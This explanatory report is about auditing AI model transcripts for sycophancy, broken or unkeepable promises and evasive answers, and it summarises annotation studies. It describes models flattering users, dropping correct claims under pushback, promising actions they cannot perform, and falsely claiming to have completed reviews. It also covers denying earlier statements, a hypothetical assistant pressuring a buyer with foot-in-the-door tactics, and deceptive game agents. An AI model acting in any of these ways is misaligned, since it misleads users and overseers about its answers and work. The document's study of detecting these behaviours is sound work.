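"This is a superb letter" gets the same dialogue act label whether or not the praise is deserved. The praise may be fair if the tenant's letter is clear, firm and correct about the date, but it is flattery if the letter is rambling and wrong.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Alignment Without Understanding* that flattery need not contain a falsehood, because it can exaggerate a partial truth or play down a fault. The assistant might rightly praise the letter's excellent tone but leave the tenant wrongly thinking that the letter is ready to send. To judge the compliment, an annotator has to read the whole letter, including the parts the assistant did not mention.

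An apology raises the opposite problem, because it can make a firm reply look like backing down. Suppose the tenant objects to "thirty days" and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry for the confusion, but clause 9 gives him thirty days." An annotator who treated apologies as a sign of sycophancy would flag this reply, even though it is correct and cites the clause she can check. Annotators need to label the apology separately from whether the assistant kept its claim.

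Silence about a flaw is the hardest case to audit, because there is no segment to label. The auditor has to list the errors in the user's message, then mark whether the assistant corrected each one, alluded to it or passed over it. Finding the errors may take an expert, such as a lawyer for a lease or a doctor for a treatment plan.

Looking for a single omission takes less work. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which is mainly about effects on users, compared a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic model in conversations about personal conflicts. GPT-4o labelled whether each reply mentioned anyone besides the user, and whether it encouraged the user to consider the other person's perspective. Two experts checked 100 replies for each label. The sycophantic model did both less often. The non-sycophantic model is used as a baseline because a reply can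 mention nobody else without being sycophantic.

An assistant is sometimes right not to mention a flaw. If the tenant had shared a poem for her mother's funeral, most people would not want the assistant to correct its metre. This may be why the experts' average rating for omitting hurtful feedback was close to neutral. Their survey had no item about leaving a plain factual error, such as the fourteen days, uncorrected, so it does not show whether they would count that as sycophancy.

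### What 14 models did when users objected

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how assistants defend or give up their claim to know something. The researchers wrote 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. A scripted user challenged the model's answer to each question, and the researchers analysed the model's next reply.

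The challenges were of six types:

- The claim is false ("That's completely false").
- It has no evidence behind it ("That's baseless").
- The model's reasoning or knowledge is poor ("Your reasoning is flawed").
- The answer contradicts what experts accept.
- The model has no right to advise ("You're not qualified to advise on this").
- The advice could do harm.

Each type came in mild, medium and strong versions. Three types suited factual questions, three suited explanations and five suited advice, for a total of 2,310 scenarios. The 14 models each answered every scenario, giving 32,340 replies. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer versions have since replaced the last two.

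Llama 3.3 70B labelled each reply on four layers and, separately, for whether it contained an explicit apology. One expert labelled 320 of the replies to check the model's labels, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of those 320.

| Layer | Labels | Main results | Kappa, two people | Kappa, model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim outcome | Maintained, modified, abandoned, replaced | 65.0% maintained; 18.4% modified; 15.1% abandoned; 1.5% replaced | 0.54 | 0.52 |
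| Authority | Kept by the model, transferred to an outside source, yielded to the user | 75.0% kept by the model | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Social strategy | Validated, neutral, resisted | 85.1% validated the user; 2.3% resisted | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Evidence | Bare assertion, reasoning, appeal to unnamed authority, named source | 55.9% gave reasoning; 12.0% named a source | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Explicit apology | Yes or no | 32.7% apologised | 0.91 | 0.94 |

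Since 85% of replies validated the user and 65% maintained the claim, at least half of all replies did both. Apologies predicted whether the model maintained its claim almost as poorly as validation did. Replies with an apology maintained the original claim 58.7% of the time, compared with 68.1% for those without one. In one example, a user doubts that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model tells the user "You are right!", repeats that the wall fell in 1989 and apologises for the error.

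Counting soothing language would therefore misjudge the models badly. An auditor who treated every apology as a sign of a changed claim would be wrong 59% of the time. The auditor would also miss about 61% of the replies in which the model did change its claim, because those contained no apology. Apologies rose from 22.5% for mild challenges to 42.4% for strong ones, without a matching rise in changed claims.

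The error would differ between models, so the count could not even be used to rank them. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 apologised, they maintained their claims more than 85% of the time. When Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B apologised, they made some concession more than half the time. Models also differed in how often they abandoned a claim altogether, from 0.8% of replies for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek 7B.

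"Validated" is a broad label, however. It covers "You are absolutely right", which concedes the point in words, but also the ordinary courtesy of "I understand your skepticism" followed by a citation of the US Constitution. An audit of sycophancy should label these separately, because a user may take the first as an admission that the original answer was wrong. Apologising for an error that never happened is also unwarranted, even if the model keeps its original claim. Alnasser and colleagues regard such replies as a quieter variant of sycophancy, in which the model appears to give in but doesn't.

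A model should maintain a claim only if the claim is right. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, checked the first answers to the factual questions and rated about 96% of them correct, so models were usually right to hold firm on those questions. The explanations and advice had no answer key, and advice alone accounts for 1,050 of the 2,310 scenarios. If a user says that a recommendation to invest heavily in cryptocurrency is dangerous, softening the recommendation may be the best response. When challenged on advice, models also often referred people to doctors or lawyers, which can be sensible or a way to avoid answering.

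Disagreement over these labels limits how finely an auditor can use them. People almost always agreed on whether a reply contained an apology, which usually includes an obvious word. They agreed much less on what had happened to the claim, mainly because the boundary between "maintained" and "modified" is unclear. In another of the examples, a model says that about a third of the US Senate is elected every two years, then says "33% or 34%" when challenged. The researchers labelled this "modified", but another annotator could reasonably call it "maintained". Merging "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raises kappa between the two people to 0.67.

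The LLM annotator had the same difficulty. On replies where both human annotators agreed about the claim, it matched their label 44.9% of the time before the merger and 85.2% after it. The 18.4% figure for modified claims is therefore less reliable than the broad division between keeping and dropping a claim. The annotator, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the 14 models, so it labelled its own replies, although a second LLM annotator found the same overall pattern.

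The easiest label to apply is thus one of the least informative about sycophancy. An auditor who chose labels by kappa alone would keep "apology" and discard "claim outcome", the label that shows whether the user ended up with the right answer.

### The voice study

Alnasser and colleagues had no real users, so they could not see whether soothing replies changed anyone's mind. Frantzi and colleagues could observe this in an experiment with 616 people in Britain. Participants rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had "not gone far enough" or "gone too far". Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes and rated the question again. A control group recorded their own thoughts instead. The researchers randomly gave the assistant one of the two positions on feminism or no position. They asked an assistant with a position to maintain it "if tenable", but did not instruct it to persuade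 anyone.

Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" assistant moved 0.96 points towards its position, and those who talked to the "too far" assistant moved 0.38 points towards its position. The assistant with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the transcripts for six rhetorical techniques and for sycophancy. The assistant praised users' insights in at least 94% of conversations in every group, so praise could not explain the different shifts in opinion. Other acts varied more. The "not far enough" assistant introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations, against 88% for the "too far" assistant. The "too far" assistant hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55%, both well above the rates in the other groups. It addressed the stated reasons of 92% of users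 who shared its position, but only 25% of those who disagreed.

The study found sycophancy in 98% of conversations with no assigned position and 87% of the others. Sycophancy was associated with how people felt about the conversation, but not with a change of opinion. On scales from 0 to 10, participants in sycophantic conversations rated the assistant's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs, their feelings 1.90 points more positive and the conversation 1.70 points more persuasive.

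The lack of a link between sycophancy and opinion change is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.54 to 0.44, which is wide enough to include a shift as large as the one the "too far" assistant produced. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, and they present the result only as an association. The study does show that an assistant can flatter people and still move them away from their own views. An auditor who assumed that sycophancy always reinforces users' opinions would have misread many of these conversations.

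Gemini marked a conversation as sycophantic if at least two of five signs were present, such as five or more instances of excessive validation, or challenges that the assistant dropped when the user resisted. Under its instructions, an assistant could be sycophantic while disagreeing. The label therefore mostly reflects how gently the assistant treated the user, and some of that gentleness may have been warranted. It also doesn't mean that the assistant went beyond the facts, since the question about feminism has no correct answer to check against.

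Its reliability is uncertain too. One researcher marked 18 of the 19 test transcripts as sycophantic and a second marked all 19, so their kappas with Gemini (0.64 and 0) are as hard to interpret as the one for leading questions. A label that applies to nearly every conversation is also of little use to an auditor deciding which ones to worry about.

### One message or a whole conversation

Some sycophancy occurs in a single message, such as "Yes, he has to pay within fourteen days," which is wrong whatever came before it. But the assistant needs at least two messages to give up a correct claim, and sometimes it retreats over many. It might tell the tenant that the lease says thirty days, then that thirty is usual, then that some landlords pay sooner, and finally that asking for fourteen is reasonable. Each message might be defensible alone, and none openly contradicts the one before it, so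 an annotator who compares only neighbouring messages will find no reversal. Comparing the first statement about the deadline with the last shows that the assistant has stopped telling her what the lease says.

Praise can build up in a similar way. One "good question" is a courtesy, but an assistant may praise every question for an hour. The voice study allows for this with a threshold of five instances, though a fixed number is easier to reach in a longer conversation. A rate per message would be fairer for comparing conversations of different lengths.

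Du and colleagues argue that what affects the harm from sycophancy also differs between a single reply and a whole conversation. In a single reply, one factor is personalisation. "That's a great idea, given your expertise in finance" may encourage a risky investment more than "That's a great idea." Over a conversation, they expect sycophancy to do less harm the more often the assistant asks users to explain their reasoning or consider alternatives. They have not tested either proposal, but annotators could label both the personalisation and the questions, since a question such as "What makes you confident about that?" is an ordinary dialogue act.

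Longer exchanges often seem to contain more sycophancy, though not for every model. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, 6.99% of replies in multi-turn conversations were sycophantic, compared with 2.53% in single-turn ones. For Qwen3-235B the rate rose from 0.15% to 2.69%, but for GPT-OSS-120B it fell from 0.81% to 0.41%. Ye and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. The pushback may have caused some of the difference, but people may also push back more on the subjects where Claude is most sycophantic.

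Test conversations have also become longer. Alnasser and colleagues stopped after one challenge, while *SPINE* (2026) continues for up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's last reply. This is closer to how a determined user argues, but different models then face different challenges, which makes their results harder to compare than replies to a fixed script.

Long conversations increase the need for reference answers. If a user makes 20 factual claims over a week and the assistant agrees with all of them, the auditor has to check all 20, or at least a random sample.

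## Commitments and promises

A homeowner with a leaking roof asks an assistant about his insurance. The assistant writes, "Your policy covers storm damage to the roof," and later, "I'll remind you on Friday to file the claim." The first sentence commits the assistant to a factual claim, which it should defend, qualify or withdraw if the homeowner questions it. The second commits it to a future action. The homeowner could lose money if the policy doesn't cover storms and he hires a roofer he can't afford, or if no reminder comes and he misses the deadline.

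### Commitments to act

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) takes its definition of a commitment from research on software agents. A commitment is written as c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, meaning that debtor x owes creditor y the action α once condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases x. Suppose the assistant tells a homeowner, "Once you have the roofer's quote, I'll remind you on Friday to file." The assistant is the debtor and the homeowner is the creditor. The condition is that the homeowner gets the quote, the action is the reminder, and the window is Friday. The homeowner can release the assistant by saying that he has already filed.

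ISO 24617-2 has separate labels for promises, offers and acceptances of requests, while Switchboard uses one tag for promises and offers. The difference matters because an offer such as "Shall I draft the claim?" doesn't bind the assistant until the user accepts it, so an annotator also has to read the user's next message.

A label for commissive acts also covers more than an auditor needs. Tang and colleagues built a detector for promises of action after the current reply and compared it with the commissive label in DailyDialog, a corpus of everyday conversations. On 300 utterances, half of them commissive, the detector flagged only 20% of the commissives, and agreement was low (kappa = 0.10). They expected this because DailyDialog's label includes accepting or declining offers and doing things within the conversation. So an auditor can't assume a classifier trained on commissives will pick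 out promises to follow up.

### Commitments to a claim

An auditor can track claims by keeping a running record of what each speaker is committed to, an idea from the philosophers Charles Hamblin, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. Speakers add a claim to their own record by asserting it or by conceding it to the other side, and remove it by retracting it. In the version used in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), a retraction also removes the claim from a shared list of agreements.

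The table applies a running record to three of the assistant's sentences, in order.

| Assistant's sentence | ISO label for the sentence alone | Entry in the running record |
|---|---|---|
| "Your policy covers storm damage to the roof." | Inform | Adds the claim that the policy covers storm damage |
| "It should cover that, depending on the wording." | Inform, marked uncertain | Weakens the claim without withdrawing it |
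| "I never said you were covered." | Inform or disagreement | Contradicts the first entry |

The record shows that the assistant hedged its earlier claim, but not whether the hedge was justified. If the homeowner has just uploaded a policy with an exclusion for old roofs, the assistant should become less certain, though it should say that it is changing its answer. If he has only complained, the assistant may be giving up a correct claim under pressure, which is a form of sycophancy.

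The denial is easier to judge because it is about the conversation itself, so an auditor can prove it false from the transcript without reading the policy. An honest assistant would have written, "I said you were covered, and I was wrong."

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, had language models keep a record of each speaker's commitments during 192 debates on British politics. A model classified each sentence as one of six moves (claiming, asking why, giving a reason, questioning, conceding or retracting) and updated the record. The six moves don't include denying that one made a claim. If the model classified "I never said you were covered" as a retraction, the record would look the same as after an honest correction. An auditor should add a label for denials and keep every entry with its message number, even if the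 speaker later withdraws the claim.

Implied claims are harder to record. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) counts what a speaker's words imply in context among the speaker's commitments. "Policies like yours nearly always cover storms" implies that the homeowner is covered, so a later "I never said yours did" would be literally true but misleading. Reworded claims are also hard to match. Robinson and colleagues used a language model to decide whether two sentences made the same claim. An auditor would need to test that step, since "covers storm damage" is not quite the same as "will pay for a new roof". None of these three works measured how often assistants deny their own earlier statements.

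### Promises an assistant cannot keep

A person who promises to call on Friday will normally still be around on Friday, but many chat assistants run only when the user writes, so they can't send a reminder unless they have a scheduling tool. "I'll remember this" is true only if the assistant has a memory that outlasts the conversation. "I've sent the photos to your insurer" is an assertion about completed work, not a promise, and it is false if the assistant sent nothing. In each case, the wording alone doesn't show whether the assistant can do what it says, or has done it.

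| Assistant's sentence | What went wrong | Where an auditor would find out |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you on Friday," with no scheduler | The promise is unkeepable | The list of the assistant's abilities |
| "I'll remind you on Friday," with a scheduler it didn't use | The assistant never set up the reminder | The tool log |
| "I've sent the photos to your insurer," but it sent nothing | The report of completed work is false | The tool log |
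| "I'll go through the photos one at a time," then it skips most of them | The assistant broke a promise it could have kept | The tool log or later messages |
| "I'll be here if you need me." | Nothing, if it is only a polite formula | The surrounding conversation |

A single code for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities would merge some of these cases. A useful test for the last case, from Lampert, Dale and Paris's *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think*, is whether the action would belong on somebody's calendar or task list. "I'll check in at nine tomorrow" would, but "I'll be here if you need me" would not.

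Tang and colleagues tested four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." With no tools and no information about their own abilities, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. In 37.2% they made a promise they could not keep, and in 8.7% they reported an action that had never happened. The automatic checker raises some false alarms, and after correcting for those, Tang and colleagues estimate a failure rate of at least 31.5%. Requests to remember something for next time had the highest failure rate, at 82% of replies.

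A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of replies under the same conditions. Its failure rate was low mostly because it said what it couldn't do, but the figure is less certain because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge. Models playing a customer service agent made fewer unkeepable promises than general assistants, but more of their promises were on behalf of other people, such as "A colleague will call you back."

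Adding tools helped but didn't solve the problem. With a memory tool, 10.4% of the open models' replies still reported an action that no tool call had performed, typically saving a preference. With a scheduler, the models failed to use it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked for details such as the time. Telling the models in plain sentences when they would run and what they could remember cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Some unkeepable promises therefore seem to come from missing information about the software, so an auditor shouldn't take an unkeepable promise as a sign of deceit.

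False reports of completed work are common in longer tasks, even among stronger models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and checked the tool logs to see which files each model had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unopened. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported reading them all in full. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to assistants' work in general.

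A tool log doesn't settle every case. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, which was true, but it had not read 85 of them. Someone has to decide whether a reader would take that sentence as a claim to have read them all. Smyth and colleagues gave this judgment to a language model, which returned the same verdict all eight times for 91% of the incomplete runs, though this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct. Most of the inconsistent verdicts were about whether the model being judged had claimed full coverage or only left a gap unmentioned.

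In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied promises that assistants make about how they will work. In all ten sessions in the default condition, Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, agreed to read files individually and then read them in a batch. Nine people who saw only the assistants' text judged which sessions had followed the instructed method. Their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa = 0.13), and the majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the assistant had complied. Language models judging the same text averaged 40% to 53% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options. Scoring from the tool logs was at least 95% accurate, although on a simpler two-way choice.

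Shin also argues mathematically that no reader, human or machine, can reliably detect the gap from text alone. The argument covers only behaviour that leaves no trace in the text. If an assistant correctly describes an odd detail deep in a file, that is some evidence that it read the file, but not that it read the files one at a time.

Research on broken promises in games is less relevant to an audit. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models acted against a publicly announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned those announcements, so the figure doesn't show how often models break their own promises.

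### How reliably annotators find commitments

Most of the earlier work on finding commitments used office email. Lampert and colleagues had three people mark commitments in messages from the energy company Enron, and found that short definitions like those common in earlier research were not enough. Agreement was much higher once the annotators had guidance on conditional and indirect commitments, although they were also labelling a different sample. It was highest for whole messages, where they didn't have to agree on which sentence contained the promise. They never fully settled when a sentence like "Let me know if you have any questions" is a real offer of help.

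Azarbonyad, Sim and White (2019), in *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email*, collected labels for over 78,000 email sentences from Enron and a technology company. Classifiers trained on one company's email worked well on that company's messages but noticeably worse on the other's. A classifier trained on email may do worse still on assistants' messages.

| What people or models labelled | Who was compared | Agreement |
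|---|---|---|
| Commitments in email sentences, short definitions (Lampert and colleagues) | Three people | Kappa 0.54 |
| Commitments in email sentences, fuller guidance (Lampert and colleagues) | Three people | Kappa 0.74 |
| Commitments in whole emails (Lampert and colleagues) | Three people | Kappa 0.78 |
| Commitments in email sentences (Azarbonyad and colleagues) | Crowd workers | Alpha 0.73 |
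| Outcome of an assistant's reply, such as an unkeepable promise or an honest refusal (Tang and colleagues) | Two people | Kappa 0.94 |
| The same outcomes (Tang and colleagues) | Automatic checker and people | Kappa 0.70 |

An agreement of 0.94 is unusually high for dialogue annotation. Tang and colleagues' annotators had a list of the assistant's tools, the full log of its tool calls and a fixed order of rules for choosing a label. All the requests also invited a promise. An auditor who has only transcripts of ordinary conversations should expect lower agreement.

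The automatic checker did far worse on ordinary conversations. Tang and colleagues ran it on about 49,000 replies from 2023 and 2024 by versions of ChatGPT without tools. When people checked 49 of the unkeepable promises it had flagged, they confirmed only seven. Most of the others were in stories or emails that the user had asked for, or described what the assistant was about to do in the same reply. After correcting for these errors, Tang and colleagues estimate about 0.4 unkeepable promises per 1,000 replies. Few users at the time asked a chatbot to do anything later. People ask current assistants to follow up more often, but the study has no equivalent figure for them.

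### Commitments drawn from users

An assistant can also get commitments from the user. It might ask the homeowner, "Can you photograph the damage tonight?" and then, "Will you call the insurer tomorrow?" This is ordinary planning, since each yes commits him to a step towards the claim he wants to make.

An assistant that sells roof surveys could use a similar sequence. It asks whether the user agrees that a dry home matters, then whether he would want the roof checked properly. After he says yes to both, it writes, "You said you wanted it checked properly, so shall I book the full survey for $400?" Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to something small makes a person more likely to agree to something larger. Standard labels would look much the same for both conversations, with questions followed by positive answers.

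An annotator can note that the photographs and the phone call serve a goal the homeowner stated himself, and that he can see where they lead. The survey serves the seller's goal, and the assistant mentioned the price only after he had agreed twice. The running record also shows that the assistant exaggerated what he had agreed to, since he wanted the roof checked but never agreed to pay for a survey. The clearest evidence may be how the assistant responds if he writes "I'd rather wait." If it drops the subject, it has made one pushy offer, but if it answers, "But you told me this mattered to you," it is using his earlier agreement as pressure.

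Reminding users of what they agreed to can be help rather than pressure. Someone trying to stop smoking may ask an assistant to hold him to his plan, and "You said no cigarettes before noon" is then the help he asked for. The release condition in the formal definition helps distinguish the two. The plan is his own, so he can release himself from it, and an assistant that keeps citing it after he has clearly called it off is pressuring him.

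An auditor could record this by adding labels for asking the user to agree to something, citing an earlier agreement, and overstating what the user agreed to. The email studies and Tang and colleagues' tests examined promises by the email's sender or the assistant, so they don't show how reliably annotators would apply these labels. The auditor would have to measure how consistently annotators label a sample of transcripts before relying on the counts.

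## Evasive answers

An evasive reply takes the place of an answer without giving the information asked for. Annotators can't identify evasion from the reply alone because it depends on the question. For example, "Our flights to Lisbon leave on Tuesdays" answers a traveller who asks which day she can fly, but it is evasive if she asked whether next Tuesday's flight is full.

A reply can stay on topic and still be evasive. An interviewer asked Senator Bob Dole whether he wanted Paul Volcker reappointed as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Dole said, "I think he's been very effective," and the interviewer asked again. In *Answers and evasions*, a study of more than 100 British and American news interviews, Clayman (2001) points out that Dole talked about Volcker but did something other than what the question called for.

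Annotators also have to read the whole reply before deciding whether it is evasive. Another politician, asked about the attractions of making unemployed people work for their benefits, criticised the alternatives for three sentences before he named an advantage. An annotator who stopped reading after the second sentence would have marked the reply as evasive.

### Other ways of not answering

Suppose the traveller asks a holiday company's assistant, "If I cancel today, will I get my full $900 back?"

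| Kind of reply | The assistant's reply | What an annotator should check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "No, you'd get $450 back." | Nothing more for this label, though the answer could be wrong |
| Open refusal | "I can't discuss refunds in this chat." | Whether it refuses the whole question |
| Honest uncertainty | "I don't know, because I can't see your booking terms." | Whether the assistant could see the terms |
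| Clarifying question | "Did you book a standard or a flexible fare?" | Whether the refund depends on the fare, and whether she has already said |
| Partial answer | "You'd get the hotel part back." | Whether it admits to leaving out the flights |
| Referral to an expert | "A consumer lawyer can tell you what you're owed." | Whether the assistant could have answered |
| Evasion | "Many customers find that changing their dates works out better." | Whether anything in the reply implies a yes or a no |

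After an open refusal, the traveller knows that she has no answer and can ask someone else. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) distinguishes evasion from "opting out", Paul Grice's term for this kind of refusal, because a speaker who opts out is more or less open about declining to answer.

Some replies, such as pleading ignorance or referring the customer elsewhere, can be honest or evasive. In *Piers Morgan interviews Donald Trump*, Bull treats pleading ignorance as a way of not answering and calls it a speciality of the former British prime minister John Major. If a customer asks about booking terms that the assistant has in front of it, "I don't know" is false. Referring the customer to a lawyer makes sense in a legal dispute, but not if the company's own terms settle the matter. An annotator can label the form of the reply from the transcript, then record separately whether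 the assistant had good reason for it, which may require checking the tool log or the booking terms.

### How politicians avoid questions

The psychologist Peter Bull counts a politician's response as a reply only if it gives the information requested, and as a non-reply if it gives none of it. Incomplete answers and answers by implication fall in between. In 33 televised interviews with four British party leaders, the average reply rate was 46%.

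Bull and his colleague Kate Mayer published a typology of non-replies in 1993, and Bull has since extended it to 36 forms. They include ignoring the question, modifying it, claiming to have answered it already, and making a political point, for example by attacking opponents or praising one's own side. Bott describes a form that Bull added after studying Theresa May's interviews, in which the speaker answers a specific question with a non-specific response that seems relevant but leaves out the detail requested. An assistant might do this by answering a specific question about a refund with "Refunds depend on several factors."

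Reply rates vary greatly with the speaker and the setting. Bull and Strawson, in *Can't answer?*, found that Theresa May replied to only 11% of the questions the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn, asked her in 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions. LSE's *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May* gives her predecessor David Cameron's rate as 20% to 23%, depending on whether Corbyn's questions came from members of the public. It also reports that May equivocated most often by making political points (92%) and ignoring the question (about 43%). The two overlap, since a speaker can ignore a question by making a political point.

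In earlier research cited in *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), politicians gave clear answers to 39% to 46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70% to 89% for non-politicians. An auditor therefore shouldn't judge an assistant by a politician's reply rate, though people outside politics don't answer everything either.

### QEvasion

A typology with 36 forms leaves few examples of each, so it is hard to train people or models to use it. The QEvasion dataset reduces the forms to nine techniques in three levels of clarity. It has 3,445 question-and-answer pairs labeled this way, from 287 interviews with four US presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden.

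| Clarity | Technique | What the speaker does | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the information in the form requested | 1,051 |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | 704 |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Leaves the listener to infer the answer | 488 |
| Ambivalent | General | Answers without the specifics requested | 386 |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Takes up the subject but makes a different point | 381 |
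| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only part of the information | 79 |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Openly refuses | 145 |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Says that he doesn't know | 119 |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | 92 |

*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes an ambivalent reply as one that "allows for multiple interpretations". About 59% of the pairs are ambivalent, but that isn't the rate of evasion, because it includes implicit and partial answers, which give at least some of the information. Dodging and deflection, which usually give none, make up 31%.

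Journalists often ask several questions at once, so the dataset's questions were split with ChatGPT, and annotators labeled the response to each one. Auditors should do the same with users' messages. In one of Clayman's examples, a reporter asks President Nixon whether he is investigating the mishandling of campaign funds and whether the charges will hurt his re-election. Nixon talks at length about the first question and never reaches the second, an omission that a single label for the whole exchange could hide.

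Three annotators labelled the same 317 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 for the three levels of clarity and 0.48 for the nine techniques. Agreement was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, 0.65 for clear versus ambivalent replies, and 0.43 for general versus implicit answers. People can therefore easily recognise an open refusal, but they often disagree about whether a vague reply contains an answer, which matters more for an audit. Most of the other pairs have only one annotator's label, so a model trained on them also learns that annotator's habits.

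### The SemEval-2026 results

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same data. For the 2026 task on evasion, Thomas and colleagues prepared 237 new question-answer pairs from 43 presidential interviews, and two annotators labeled each pair. The main score was F1 with every label weighted equally. Of the 124 teams that registered, 41 appear on the leaderboard for clarity and 33 on the one for evasion techniques.

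The team TeleAI won both, with 0.89 for clarity and 0.68 for techniques. The runners-up scored 0.85 and 0.61, and the median for techniques was about 0.52. These scores are somewhat inflated, because a system got credit for matching either annotator. They are also imprecise for rare techniques. If partial answers were as rare in the new data as in QEvasion, there would be about five of them, yet they would count for a ninth of the score.

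Thomas and colleagues write that the best system for classifying techniques only matched an earlier baseline of 0.68. That baseline appears to be a fine-tuned Llama 2 model's score on the three levels of clarity, derived from its predicted techniques, rather than its score on the nine techniques themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't show that progress has stalled.

TeleAI's method is a useful template for an audit. Its system first looked for clarifying questions, claims of ignorance and open refusals, and rechecked uncertain cases. It sorted the other replies into the remaining six techniques, then derived each reply's level of clarity from its technique. Four of the top seven teams on clarity also chose a technique first. Better models or prompts may partly explain their success, but choosing a technique first also lets an auditor see why the system called a reply unclear.

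*CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) notes that part of the released data has three technique labels for each pair, and that disagreement among them shows how hard the techniques are to tell apart. An auditor could also keep each annotator's label instead of settling on one. If two annotators find an answer in a reply and a third doesn't, some users may not find it either.

### From politicians to assistants

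An annotator can apply the same basic method to assistants by identifying each question, looking for the requested information in the reply, and noting whether the assistant admits to leaving any out. The labels also work in at least one other language, since *PolERo* (2026) applies the same approach to 3,574 items from Romanian political speech. But none of these datasets contains an assistant's replies, so the agreement and model scores may not hold for assistants.

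QEvasion has no label for referring someone to an expert, so an annotator might reasonably label a referral as declining or deflection. Assistants often refer people to doctors and lawyers, so an audit needs a separate label for this. An audit also needs to treat clarifying questions more carefully. A president who asks a reporter to explain a question may be stalling, but an assistant often can't answer "How much will it cost?" without knowing what the user wants to buy.

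Professional interviewers listen for evasion and press for an answer. Users may not, so an auditor shouldn't treat the lack of a follow-up question as evidence that the assistant answered.

The largest difference is that an assistant may be evasive because of a policy, which may be an instruction from its operator that the user has never seen. Politicians also cite policies. When an interviewer asked Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin which way interest rates were going, he said that for three and a half years his policy had been not to comment on markets. Clayman observes that this sort of refusal seems less personal and discourages further questions.

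The wording of a company's instructions can determine whether the assistant is evasive. If the instruction is "Tell customers that you can't discuss refunds", the assistant refuses openly. If it is "When customers ask about refunds, suggest new dates", the assistant evades the question, and may be following the instruction faithfully. The transcript alone won't show whether an evasion came from such an instruction, the model's training or a misreading of the question. A company may have good reasons to withhold information, such as another customer's privacy, but they rarely justify hiding the refusal.

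### Deceptive agents in *Among Us*

If evasive speakers used different dialogue acts from frank ones, an auditor could look for those acts instead of examining every question. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) tests a similar idea in the game *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks, and a few are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote on whom to eject. The researchers ran 1,100 text-only games between agents that all used Llama 3.2, now an old model. They then used Gemini to sort 34,882 utterances from the discussions into Searle's classes.

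Impostors and crewmates used nearly the same mix of dialogue acts. Directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next," made up 98.1% of impostors' utterances and 99.3% of crewmates'. Representatives (assertives) made up 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. The difference is statistically significant, but an auditor who flagged every representative would miss more than 98% of what the impostors said.

Even these small differences are doubtful, because the labels were unstable. Gemini labelled the set three times and gave the same label every time to only 40.9% of utterances. If each run had found 98% directives, at least 94% of the labels would have matched, so at least one run must have found far fewer. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 utterances agreed on 72% of them. At least one of them chose a label other than directive in each disagreement, so they must have used other labels much more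 often than Gemini's final figures suggest.

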